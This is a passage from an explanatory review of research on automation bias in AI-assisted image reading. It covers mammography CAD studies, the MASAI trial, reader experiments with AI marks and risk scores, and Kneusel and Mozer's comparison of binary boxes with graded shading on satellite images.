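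Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's conclusion, but mammograms with more marks may also have contained more tissue that needed a careful look. They could not confirm that radiologists spent the extra seconds looking at the marks. Still, the result counts against the idea that radiologists ignore the marks.

Radiologists may learn to dismiss marks without knowing the odds accurately. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) asked 28 radiologists to estimate the chance of cancer from its prevalence, a program's detection and false-alarm rates, and the program's verdict on a mammogram they could not see. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the program flags 95% of women with cancer and half of those without it, a flagged woman has slightly less than a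 1% chance of cancer.

Across all the combinations of rates, the radiologists' estimates averaged 30 percentage points too high and did not vary significantly with prevalence. Only three of the 28 radiologists specialised in mammography, and none saw an image, so the experiment provides little evidence of how specialists treat actual marks. It does suggest that telling radiologists a program's error rates would not be enough to teach them how much to trust a mark.

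### Before and after film CAD

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in community practice in 2007. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three American states. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare their results with CAD to their earlier results and to those of the other 36.

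Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20% after the seven facilities adopted CAD. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could have been due to chance. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, at 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) adds that the facilities recalled 32% more women.

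The d-prime calculated from sensitivity and specificity was about 2.1 both before and after. The marks seem to have made radiologists more willing to recall women, but no better or worse at recognising cancer. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported the same pattern in a test with 120 cases, including 31 women with interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear result. Nineteen radiologists read the cases with and without CAD. With it, 17 found more cancers and all 19 recalled more healthy women, but d-prime stayed at about 0.5.

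Fenton's team reported lower accuracy with CAD, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.871, compared with 0.919 without it. That comparison included the 36 facilities that never used CAD, where the women were older and the radiologists more experienced. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but the result depends on how well the adjustment worked. The before-and-after figures are stronger evidence of extra false alarms than of poorer judgement.

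Fenton's team estimated that CAD would lead to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found, assuming the uncertain rise in sensitivity was real. There were only 156 cancers at the seven facilities after they adopted CAD, and the team calculated that a reliable test of its effect on sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Interval cancers were slightly more common with CAD (0.76 against 0.62 per 1,000), but the difference was not statistically significant.

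Some radiologists are better than others, so the researchers also looked at 107 who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, often because only some of the sites where they worked had it.

| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton: seven facilities before and after | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
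| Lehman and colleagues: all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues: the 107 who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The 107 radiologists' sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower when they used CAD. This is the strongest clinical evidence that film-era and early digital CAD made radiologists miss cancers, and it is consistent with the laboratory results. If the software marked 76% of the cancers and did not change how often radiologists found those, their miss rate for unmarked cancers would have to rise by about 26 points to account for the drop. In Alberdi's study, readers' miss rate for cancers in cases with no marks rose by 25 points.

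The agreement may be a coincidence. Lehman and colleagues did not report which cancers the software had marked, and they urged caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, so the figure without CAD comes from far fewer mammograms. If cancer was as common in those as in all the mammograms read without CAD, they included about 226 cancers, of which the radiologists missed only about two dozen.

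The sites could also have differed in ways unrelated to the marks. For example, a radiologist may have had better images or easier cases at the site without CAD. Radiologists may also have used CAD for the mammograms they found most difficult. The researchers adjusted this comparison for each woman's age, race and time since her last mammogram, but such adjustments can't remove every difference.

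Specificity fell clearly in Fenton's study but not in the later one. Radiologists may have become better at rejecting false marks with experience, or the newer programs may have made fewer of them. Either would explain why the extra recalls disappeared, but not why the 107 radiologists found fewer cancers. That could happen if they had learned to dismiss marks but still treated unmarked tissue as safe. Research on alarms also suggests that this combination is possible.

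Lehman and colleagues cite a large test with digital mammograms in which CAD neither helped nor harmed radiologists' performance. They estimate that American insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for CAD, which is a lot to spend for no benefit. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports that Fenton, in a commentary on their study, called on Medicare to stop covering CAD.

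### The case for CAD

Defenders of CAD had already objected to Fenton's study. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, told Ridley that the radiologists using CAD were less experienced and still learning to use it, and that the women at the other facilities had a higher risk of cancer. Others pointed out that the software was old.

Recalls rose at the same seven facilities after they adopted CAD, so differences between facilities can't easily explain the rise. Fenton replied that these facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, and that leaving out the first three months made little difference. Lehman and colleagues later left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and also found no benefit. Their study used newer digital images, which partly addresses the complaint about old technology, but all the programs in both studies are now obsolete.

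After the facilities adopted CAD, a larger share of the cancers they found were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this was a benefit Fenton had undervalued, because most DCIS found by mammography would become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these growths might never have caused harm, or that radiologists might have caught them later without CAD. Counting cancers can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the women without treatment.

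Another defence of CAD is that radiologists were using it in the wrong order. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* notes that the FDA requires them to interpret the mammogram before they look at the marks, and not to dismiss a suspicious finding because the software didn't mark it. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of Fenton's study, gave Ridley the same advice: "trust your readings". Neither Fenton nor Lehman measured how often radiologists followed the rule. If many ignored it, CAD might work better when radiologists follow it more strictly, but the studies would still show CAD's effect in ordinary clinics.

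Studies that required radiologists to record a decision before seeing the marks gave more favourable results. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists found 41 cancers on the first reading and eight more after seeing the marks, an increase of 19.5%. Their recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In *Screening mammograms*, CAD added eight cancers to the 105 that the radiologists had already found, an increase of 7.6%.

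Levman (2013) reviewed how clinical studies measured CAD's effect on sensitivity and argued that a study's method can affect its conclusion. Reading each mammogram twice, first without CAD's marks and then with them, favours CAD because radiologists who are not allowed to withdraw a suspicion after seeing the marks can only add to the number of cancers detected. This method can also overstate the benefit if radiologists search less carefully at first because they know marks will follow. Comparing separate groups of mammograms, read with and without CAD, avoids both problems, but differences between the groups can distort the result.

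Random assignment would remove most of those differences, but the main trials have tested marks as a replacement for a human reader. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), researchers assigned 31,057 women in England to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with CAD, or both ways. Such a trial can show whether a screening service needs a second reader, but not how well one person would have read the same mammograms without marks.

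### The MASAI trial

The same limitation applies to MASAI, a Swedish trial of current AI. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *The Lancet* published the results (HealthDay, 2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
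| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. These results show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse than standard screening, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

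The gain in sensitivity came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. There were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers found would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early could still help some women, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

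In MASAI, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious places. One radiologist read most of the mammograms instead of two, while two radiologists read those with the highest scores. The better sensitivity could have come from the marks, from the risk scores, or from giving the riskiest mammograms more attention.

The trial's results limit how much harm the whole arrangement could have done. If radiologists had overlooked cancers because they had no mark, some of those cancers would have appeared as interval cancers, and the AI group did not have more of these. But radiologists could still have missed more unmarked cancers if they found enough additional marked ones to offset the loss. To isolate the effect of marks, researchers would have to give two groups the same risk scores and number of readers, and show the marks to only one group.

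### A clinic with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American study can come closer to testing what AI adds to a reader's own work. Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins Medicine compared 21,630 mammograms from 2022 and 2023, before their radiologists began using Transpara, with 24,520 from 2024 and 2025. All were tomosynthesis scans, which show the breast as a stack of thin slices.

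In *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, Allegretto reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women before they had the AI software and 7.0 with it. Their recall rate was 12.3% before and 12.8% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

These results don't contradict MASAI. With about 145 cancers in the first period and 171 in the second, the change in detection could plausibly lie between 1.2 fewer and 1.8 more per 1,000 women. That range includes the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 in the Swedish trial. The American radiologists also recalled far more women to begin with, which may have left fewer cancers for the software to add. Because the study compared two periods, changes in staff or patients could have hidden a small benefit or harm.

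The software's risk categories were much more informative than an old CAD mark.

| Software's risk category | Share of women | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.3% | 8.5% | 0.5 |
| Intermediate | 34.9% | 17.9% | 8.4 |
| Elevated | 3.8% | 35.7% | 98 |

Radiologists found cancer in about one in ten women in the elevated category, whereas only about one in 670 of the old marks was on a cancer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a category describes a whole examination and a mark describes one place. But a radiologist has much more reason to look closely when one woman in ten has cancer. Clearing almost two thirds of the elevated group was reasonable, because most of those women were healthy.

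A low score was correspondingly more reassuring, which could encourage over-reliance. The radiologists recalled a smaller share of low-risk women but didn't clear them automatically. About 40% of all recalls came from the low-risk group, although it contained only eight of the 171 cancers.

The software left 15 of the 171 cancers unmarked, including all eight in the low-risk group. Ten of the 15 were invasive. Radiologists found all 15, since the 171 cancers account for the full detection rate of 7.0 per 1,000 women. They were therefore still searching unmarked tissue and finding some cancers there. Researchers would also have to count the cancers that neither the software nor the radiologist caught, which can take years to appear, to learn how many the radiologists overlooked.

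## Experienced breast screeners and the cancers that current AI leaves unmarked

Nobody yet knows how many unmarked cancers the Johns Hopkins radiologists overlooked. In a reader test, researchers can count missed cancers right away because they already know which women had cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Automation bias in action* with ten people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain. These readers had a median of 14 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the results.

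### Sixty mammograms, read twice

The readers judged 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with Lunit's program, which outlined every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. An eye tracker recorded their gaze in both rounds.

The researchers chose cases so that the program would be wrong on nearly half of them. It had missed 14 cancers and put false marks on the scans of 14 healthy women. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and left the scans of six healthy women unmarked. The table shows how the median reader did on the cases the program got wrong. Each percentage is based on a small number of women.

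| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the program missed | 71% (10 women) | 39% (5 or 6 women) |
| 14 healthy women with false marks | 21% (3 women) | 39% (5 or 6 women) |

With AI, the typical reader missed more than twice as many of the unmarked cancers as when reading alone. The same readers resisted false marks, and cleared more of the healthy women with such marks than they had alone. A reader can check a mark by looking at the tissue inside it, but has no particular place to check when a mark is missing.

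For some of the missed cancers, the AI may have marked the wrong area rather than nothing. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which could mean either. Alberdi and colleagues separated the two cases and found a larger loss when the program had marked nothing.

### Scores on the marks but not on the rest

Oddly, false marks made readers more willing to clear a woman. Without AI, the typical reader had recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women, so their tissue must have looked suspicious to people too. The scores may explain the change, since a low score gave readers a reason to dismiss tissue they had worried about. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three false marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI.

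Readers had no such guidance outside the marks. The information about marked tissue was graded, while the information about unmarked tissue was still all-or-nothing.

Du-Crow and colleagues found that people took a mark's score into account but treated a missing mark almost as proof that there was no target. In *Suspicious minds*, their test of marks shown on request, untrained people were more likely to report a target when the mark had a high score. In the first experiment, they typically reported 93% of the true marks they uncovered and 71% of the false ones, but only about 1% of the places where no mark appeared. Reporting so few of these places was partly sensible, because most had no target and people may have clicked on many of them without much suspicion.

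A second experiment added a graded warning, a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. People spent longer on images with high scores and made more false alarms on them, but their overall detection rate did not rise significantly (67% against 64%). Developers are trying other ways to convey doubt. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes mammography AI that indicates how reliable its own reading is.

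### A general reluctance to recall

Taib's readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. They recalled fewer of the women with unmarked cancers, and the share of healthy women with false marks whom they recalled also fell, from 79% to 61%.

The bell-curve method behind d-prime can be used to estimate how much a general shift could explain. A shift just large enough to produce the fall in recalls among the healthy women would have lowered detection of the unmarked cancers from 71% to about 51%. That would account for 20 points of the 32-point fall and leave 12 specific to those cancers. The estimate is crude because it uses medians and applies a shift from one set of women to another. If low scores on the false marks caused much of the fall in recalls, the general shift was smaller.

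*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also tested Lunit's program, with a higher threshold of 40, and found a similar pattern. AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. The average time for two radiologists to read a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The AI itself may therefore make radiologists more willing to clear women.

A missed cancer harms the woman just as much whether the reader searched carelessly or was reluctant to recall her, but the remedy may differ. Making readers search longer would not help much if they had already seen the cancer and decided not to recall her.

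### What the eye movements explain

Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" by showing that readers looked less at the images that contained cancer. The differences are too small to support such a strong conclusion. On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading.

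People normally make about three fixations a second, so these figures probably count only some of them. Losing one fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but an average for the whole reading can't show that. Researchers would need to sort the misses by Kundel's scheme, separating cancers that readers never looked at from those they looked at and dismissed.

The other difference was that fixations on healthy women with false marks shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this drop for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false marks. Taib and colleagues interpret it as a quicker, more superficial review, yet the readers made better decisions about these women. Readers also looked slightly less in the other group, where their decisions were worse, so less looking can't be treated as a measure of harm.

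According to Hall, the readers' gaze changed only when the program was wrong. This is hard to explain, because readers could not know in advance which marks were wrong or which unmarked images contained cancer. If the absence of marks made them search less, they should also have searched less on unmarked images of healthy women. The test included only six such women, perhaps too few to reveal a change of a few percent.

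### The order of the rounds and the choice of cases

Every reader worked without AI first and with it second. Remembering the cases should have helped in the second round, so memory probably doesn't explain the loss. But the readers might have recalled fewer women the second time even without AI, for example because they were bored or thought they had recalled too many before. Giving half of them AI in the first round instead would have separated its effect from the effect of order.

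The study had only ten readers, but sensitivity seems to have fallen for all of them. The p-value for the fall was 0.002, and with ten readers the researchers' test can give a value that low only if all ten did worse. Chance differences between readers are therefore an unlikely explanation. The result could still depend on the program used or on the specific cancers, of which there were only 14.

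The choice of cases matters more for judging what would happen in a clinic. The program missed 35% of the cancers in the test, compared with about 10% in its tuning data at the same threshold. If the missed cancers had no marks at all, 14 of the 20 unmarked women in the test had cancer. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 1,900 women whom their software rated as low risk. A radiologist who took a lack of marks as reassuring would usually be right in that clinic but usually wrong in Taib's test.

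The test therefore measures how much readers lose when the program fails, but not how often it fails. The size of the loss could also differ in a clinic. Two thirds of the women in the test had cancer, and Kunar's experiments suggest that missing marks do more harm when cancers are rare. On the other hand, readers in a clinic know that a mistake could harm a patient. Taib's readers also had little experience with AI, and more practice could make them more careful or more complacent.

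In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or a limited design. That seems fair for the 32-point figure. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Alberdi's and Taplin's studies found an effect in the same direction with much older software.

### The gain needed to offset the loss

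Readers who lose 32 points on unmarked cancers can still find more cancers overall if they gain enough on the marked ones. The net-change formula gives the gain they would need. As an illustration, suppose the loss stays at 32 points whatever share of cancers the program marks:

**Gain needed = 32 × share unmarked ÷ share marked**

If the AI marks 80% of cancers, readers must gain 8 points on the marked cancers to break even. If it marks 90%, they need about 3.6 points. If it marks 65%, as the program did in Taib's test, they need about 17.

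Readers can't always gain that much. If they already find 90% of the marked cancers alone, finding all of them would add only 10 percentage points. That would be enough if the program marked 80% or 90% of cancers, but not if it marked 65%. The loss may also grow as the program improves, as it did in Moher's experiment.

Taib and colleagues recommend thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also warn developers not to increase the number of marks. A lower threshold would add marks, so meeting both demands requires a better classifier. In their test, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, although images with many marks may also have been harder to read.

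A clinic may not know what share of cancers its AI marks, and that share can change after a software update. In an editorial on the study, the breast radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each clinic regularly test its AI on cases that represent its own patients. She warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might not notice if it became worse.

### Higher accuracy with a narrower search

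Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found a better overall result with a different program, Transpara, which Johns Hopkins uses, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve breast screening radiologists, with a median of 12 years' experience, read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They read the mammograms both with and without the program.

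| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. The d-prime calculated from these rates rose from about 2.1 to 2.5. D-prime had not changed at the facilities Fenton studied when radiologists began using film CAD.

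The radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast with AI, yet they became more accurate. In Drew's first letter experiment, coverage fell by less than a twentieth, but people missed many more unmarked targets. A narrower search does little harm if the program directs it to the right places, so the area searched poorly predicts how many cancers readers will miss.

The program seems to have made few errors on these cases. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. But the radiologists could still have missed more of the unmarked cancers with AI than without it, even if they did better on average. If the program had marked 90% of the 75 cancers, seven or eight would have been unmarked. A 32-point drop in detection on those would mean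 two or three more missed cancers per radiologist. The average radiologist found about four more cancers with AI, so the gain on marked cancers could have outweighed a loss of that size.

Transpara also gave each woman an overall risk category, so radiologists had more to go on than its marks. Jessie Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores led them to look again. Relying on the score saves effort when it is right, but a falsely low score could have the same effect as a missing mark.

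Boxes can also widen a search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays with and without simulated boxes. When a box correctly marked a lung nodule or mass, the radiologists' gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than without boxes, and they spent about five seconds longer on the image. However, they always read the X-rays with boxes first, so they may have been more thorough because the test was new.

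Twenty-four of the nodules and masses had no box or only a misplaced one. The three radiologists responded very differently to these, according to counts calculated from the published rates.

| Found without a correct box, out of 24 | Session without boxes | Session with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 14 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 | 13 |

The second radiologist agreed with the boxes on about 95% of all the images. This improved the radiologist's overall results, raising specificity from 63% to 82% and sensitivity from 79% to 81%. But the radiologist now also missed almost all the nodules that the boxes missed. The other two readers found slightly more of these nodules in the session with boxes. A study of three people can't show how common such heavy reliance is, but this one shows that a single reader can account for all of an average loss.

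### What experience protects against

Experience seems to help radiologists reject false marks. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, with and without software that marks aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery). Half the scans had at least one false mark. Each radiologist read some scans with AI in the first session and the rest with AI in the second, which avoids the problem of a fixed order.

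Three of the radiologists were residents with no more than a year's experience of reading brain scans. Without AI, they were certain in 63% of their judgements that a falsely marked place contained no aneurysm. With AI, this fell to 23%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The rate fell less for three board-certified radiologists, from 60% to 47%, and stayed at 63% for three specialists in brain imaging.

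The residents also gained the most from correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the other two groups found nearly all either way. Pesapane describes a similar benefit in mammography, where AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists.

Kim and colleagues did not test scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed its makers had designed it to miss very few, and they showed little concern about what it might leave unmarked. False marks did not sway the specialists, who still read the scans 23% faster with AI. They may have saved that time by searching unmarked arteries less carefully, which would do no harm in a test without missed aneurysms.

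Experience may protect against false marks but not missing ones because it helps specialists judge what they examine. A specialist who examines a marked loop in an artery can recognise it as harmless, but that skill can't help with a cancer or an aneurysm the specialist never examines. It could help a reader who sees an unmarked cancer and hesitates, but only if the reader trusts that judgement over the lack of a mark.

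*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that tested a different error. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide the next step. A simulated AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. Sánchez reports that when it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. Because these radiologists were shown a specific wrong answer, they could have searched the whole mammogram carefully and still accepted it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people stop searching when there is no mark.

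The fall may also overstate the harm from wrong advice, because it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, which may have helped. To measure the harm alone, the researchers would have needed to know how often the radiologists chose the right category without any suggestion.

Later experiments found smaller effects. Pesapane's group gave six breast radiologists AI categories that were one step wrong in 30% of cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed 36% of the wrong suggestions when they saw the AI's category first. When they made their own judgement first, they wrongly changed their minds in 34% of cases, so a first reading without AI gave little protection. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than the most experienced (42% against 30%), although each group had only two people. In *Stuck on Suggestions*,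 Aubreville (2026) tested 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, and found that wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. More experienced participants again depended less on the AI.

Experience of working with AI could have a different effect from experience of reading images. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of their colonoscopies without AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without it. The software may not be the cause, because the patients may have differed between the two periods. If it was, people who use marks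 regularly may search less well even when the marks are off. A test that used their unaided search as the baseline would then underestimate how much the marks had worsened their search.

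## Satellite images: binary boxes against graded shading

Most of the people who missed unmarked targets in these experiments had worked with all-or-nothing marks, so their results can't show whether highlighting in general causes the misses or only this form of it. Kneusel and Mozer tested this by showing people the same computer predictions as either binary boxes or graded shading.

They expected shading to work better because people can learn to trust an imperfect program if it shows high confidence only where it is usually right. Shading also makes some places stand out more than others, so it can guide searchers without overriding their own ideas about where to look. Someone looking for a restaurant can take a faint tint beside a main road more seriously than the same tint in a wood.

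Graded displays were already common in map-making. Some programs label each part of a satellite image as forest, water or farmland and fade the doubtful areas towards white. Others let the analyst switch to a map of the program's confidence in its labels. Kneusel and Mozer knew of no search software that did anything similar.

### One network, two displays

The researchers trained a neural network to recognise McDonald's restaurants in greyscale photographs of American towns. They used 2,992 photographs with a restaurant and about ten times as many without one, taken nearby so that the roads, trees and buildings would look similar. On separate test patches, the network recognised 88.6% of the restaurants at a threshold of 0.5.

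The researchers made both displays from the same smoothed probability map. For the hard version, they drew red boxes around the peaks that reached 0.5. For the soft version, they tinted the photograph red, with the strength of the colour at each point set by the map's value there. A place that scored 0.9 looked strongly red, one at 0.4 looked paler, and one near zero stayed grey. The tint did not change the photograph's brightness, so the original detail remained visible.

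A restaurant that scored 0.4 therefore got a visible tint with graded shading but no box with binary marking. Shading also ranked the places above the threshold, whereas six identical boxes did not show which to check first.

### Digits in a grid

Before using photographs, Kneusel and Mozer ran four simpler experiments. People recruited online looked for handwritten 2s in a grid of digits on a pale blue background. A simulated classifier gave each digit a score, and digits with higher scores looked darker.

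In the first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to find ten 2s among 100 digits. Shading from even a weak classifier, with a d-prime of 0.75, seemed to help, as people found eight of the 2s in 10.7 seconds with it and 11.4 seconds without any shading. Kneusel and Mozer advise caution about this result because they compared the conditions in several ways, and the time taken to find five 2s did not differ reliably. In the second experiment, shading from a better classifier reduced the time each additional digit in the grid added to the search, which suggests that the shading guided people's search.

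The third experiment used three weak classifiers to compare hard highlighting with soft, or graded, highlighting. In the hard version, all digits that scored above 0.5 were equally dark and all the others were equally faint. The 41 participants found more 2s with the soft version, but the advantage was small to medium.

The distributions behind the simulated scores show how much information the threshold discarded. With the best of the three classifiers, knowing only that a digit scored above 0.5 raised the odds that it was a 2 by a factor of 2.7. The exact score was more useful, because a score of 0.6 raised the odds by a factor of only 1.4 and a score of 0.9 by 7.2. People with the hard version could not tell a digit that scored 0.6 from one that scored 0.9 by their shade.

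This experiment is the cleanest test of grading, since both versions used shades of grey. It is less informative about CAD boxes, because both versions made low-scoring digits harder to see, while CAD boxes leave the unmarked parts of an image unchanged.

In the fourth experiment, 31 people searched grids containing zero, one or two 2s and decided for themselves when to stop. The experiment did not test hard highlights. Better classifiers helped people find the 2s faster and, when a grid had two, miss fewer of them. Random shading seemed to give worse results than no shading, so graded highlights can also do harm if the classifier is bad enough.

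### Finding restaurants

The fifth experiment switched to photographs, each with exactly one restaurant. Each of the 84 participants used two of the three displays (boxes, shading or neither) and clicked until they found the restaurant. One group averaged 5.4 seconds with shading and 9.7 seconds with neither. Another averaged 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 seconds with boxes. Participants clicked an average of 3.6 wrong places with shading, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 with neither.

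That experiment could not test the main worry about highlights, because nobody could miss a restaurant in it. In experiment 6, Kneusel and Mozer removed the restaurant from a third of the photographs and let people say there was none. Ninety people each saw 36 photographs, with the three displays mixed together. A wrong click set off a buzzer, but people could go on searching. In experiment 7, another 90 people did the same task but could submit only one answer per photograph, and only afterwards learned whether it was right.

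| | No highlights | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 6: restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Experiment 6: time to clear an empty photograph | 9.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Experiment 7: restaurants found | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Experiment 7: d-prime, all participants pooled | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

People did best with shading, as the researchers had predicted. But the boxes also helped a great deal, which does not fit the usual account of hard highlights. The share of restaurants people found was 19 percentage points higher with boxes than without help in experiment 6, and 11 points higher in experiment 7.

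Some of the benefit in experiment 6 may have come from guessing. Because a wrong click carried almost no penalty, participants could click on each box in turn and wait for the buzzer to stop. Experiment 7 ruled out that strategy. Detection fell steeply with all three displays, but the boxes still helped.

People with either kind of highlight also did better than the network alone, which had a d-prime between 1.97 and 2.19, depending on the threshold. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that the network was probably better at recognising the details of roofs and car parks, while people could use the wider layout of the town, since these restaurants often stand on major streets and at intersections.

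The d-prime values need some care, because a false alarm could occur anywhere in a photograph. The researchers treated each photograph as 100 separate places and converted the share of empty photographs with a false alarm into a rate per place:

**False-alarm rate per place = 1 − (1 − share of empty photographs with a false alarm)^(1/100)**

The published results for false alarms are inconsistent. Kneusel and Mozer write that people chose a wrong place on more of the empty photographs when they had highlights. But the detection rates and d-prime values imply that false alarms fell, from about 22% of empty photographs without highlights to 11% with boxes and 9% with shading. If false alarms rose, the highlights improved people's judgement less than the d-prime values suggest. If the rate had been 22% for every display, d-prime would have been about 2.3 with boxes and 2.4 with shading, still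 higher than the 1.90 without highlights.

### Why the boxes did no measurable harm

Kneusel and Mozer divided the restaurants in experiment 6 by network score to look for the expected loss on unmarked targets. The network scored 76% of the restaurants above 0.5. People did not find significantly fewer of the other 24% with boxes than without help (p = 0.54). Drew had found a loss of 25 points on unmarked targets in the letter experiment.

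Each person saw only about two low-scoring restaurants per display, or roughly 170 across all 90 people. The test could therefore easily have missed a moderate loss of ten percentage points, although it would probably have detected one of 25 points.

Highlights could also do less harm to these participants, who were new to the task and found fewer than half of the restaurants without help, while Drew's participants found 81% of the letters. Professional image analysts would probably find more restaurants unaided, so highlights could help them less with marked restaurants and make them miss more of the unmarked ones. Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would benefit.

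The boxes were also poor evidence of a restaurant. Every photograph had at least two boxes and the average was six, so only about one box in 12 surrounded a restaurant. Someone who had rejected all the boxes in a photograph still had roughly a one in three chance of finding a restaurant elsewhere, so it was worth continuing to search. Moher's participants also kept searching when the circles were usually wrong, and did not miss more of the unmarked targets. When a photograph had no restaurant, people in experiment 6 spent about as long on it with boxes as without, so there is no sign that the boxes made them stop early.

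Other parts of the design could have limited reliance on the boxes. The displays changed from one photograph to the next, so people still had to search a third of the photographs for themselves. In experiment 5, the instructions also warned people that the restaurant might be outside all the boxes. Two thirds of the photographs in experiment 6 contained a restaurant, and Kunar's studies suggest that missing marks do more harm when targets are rare.

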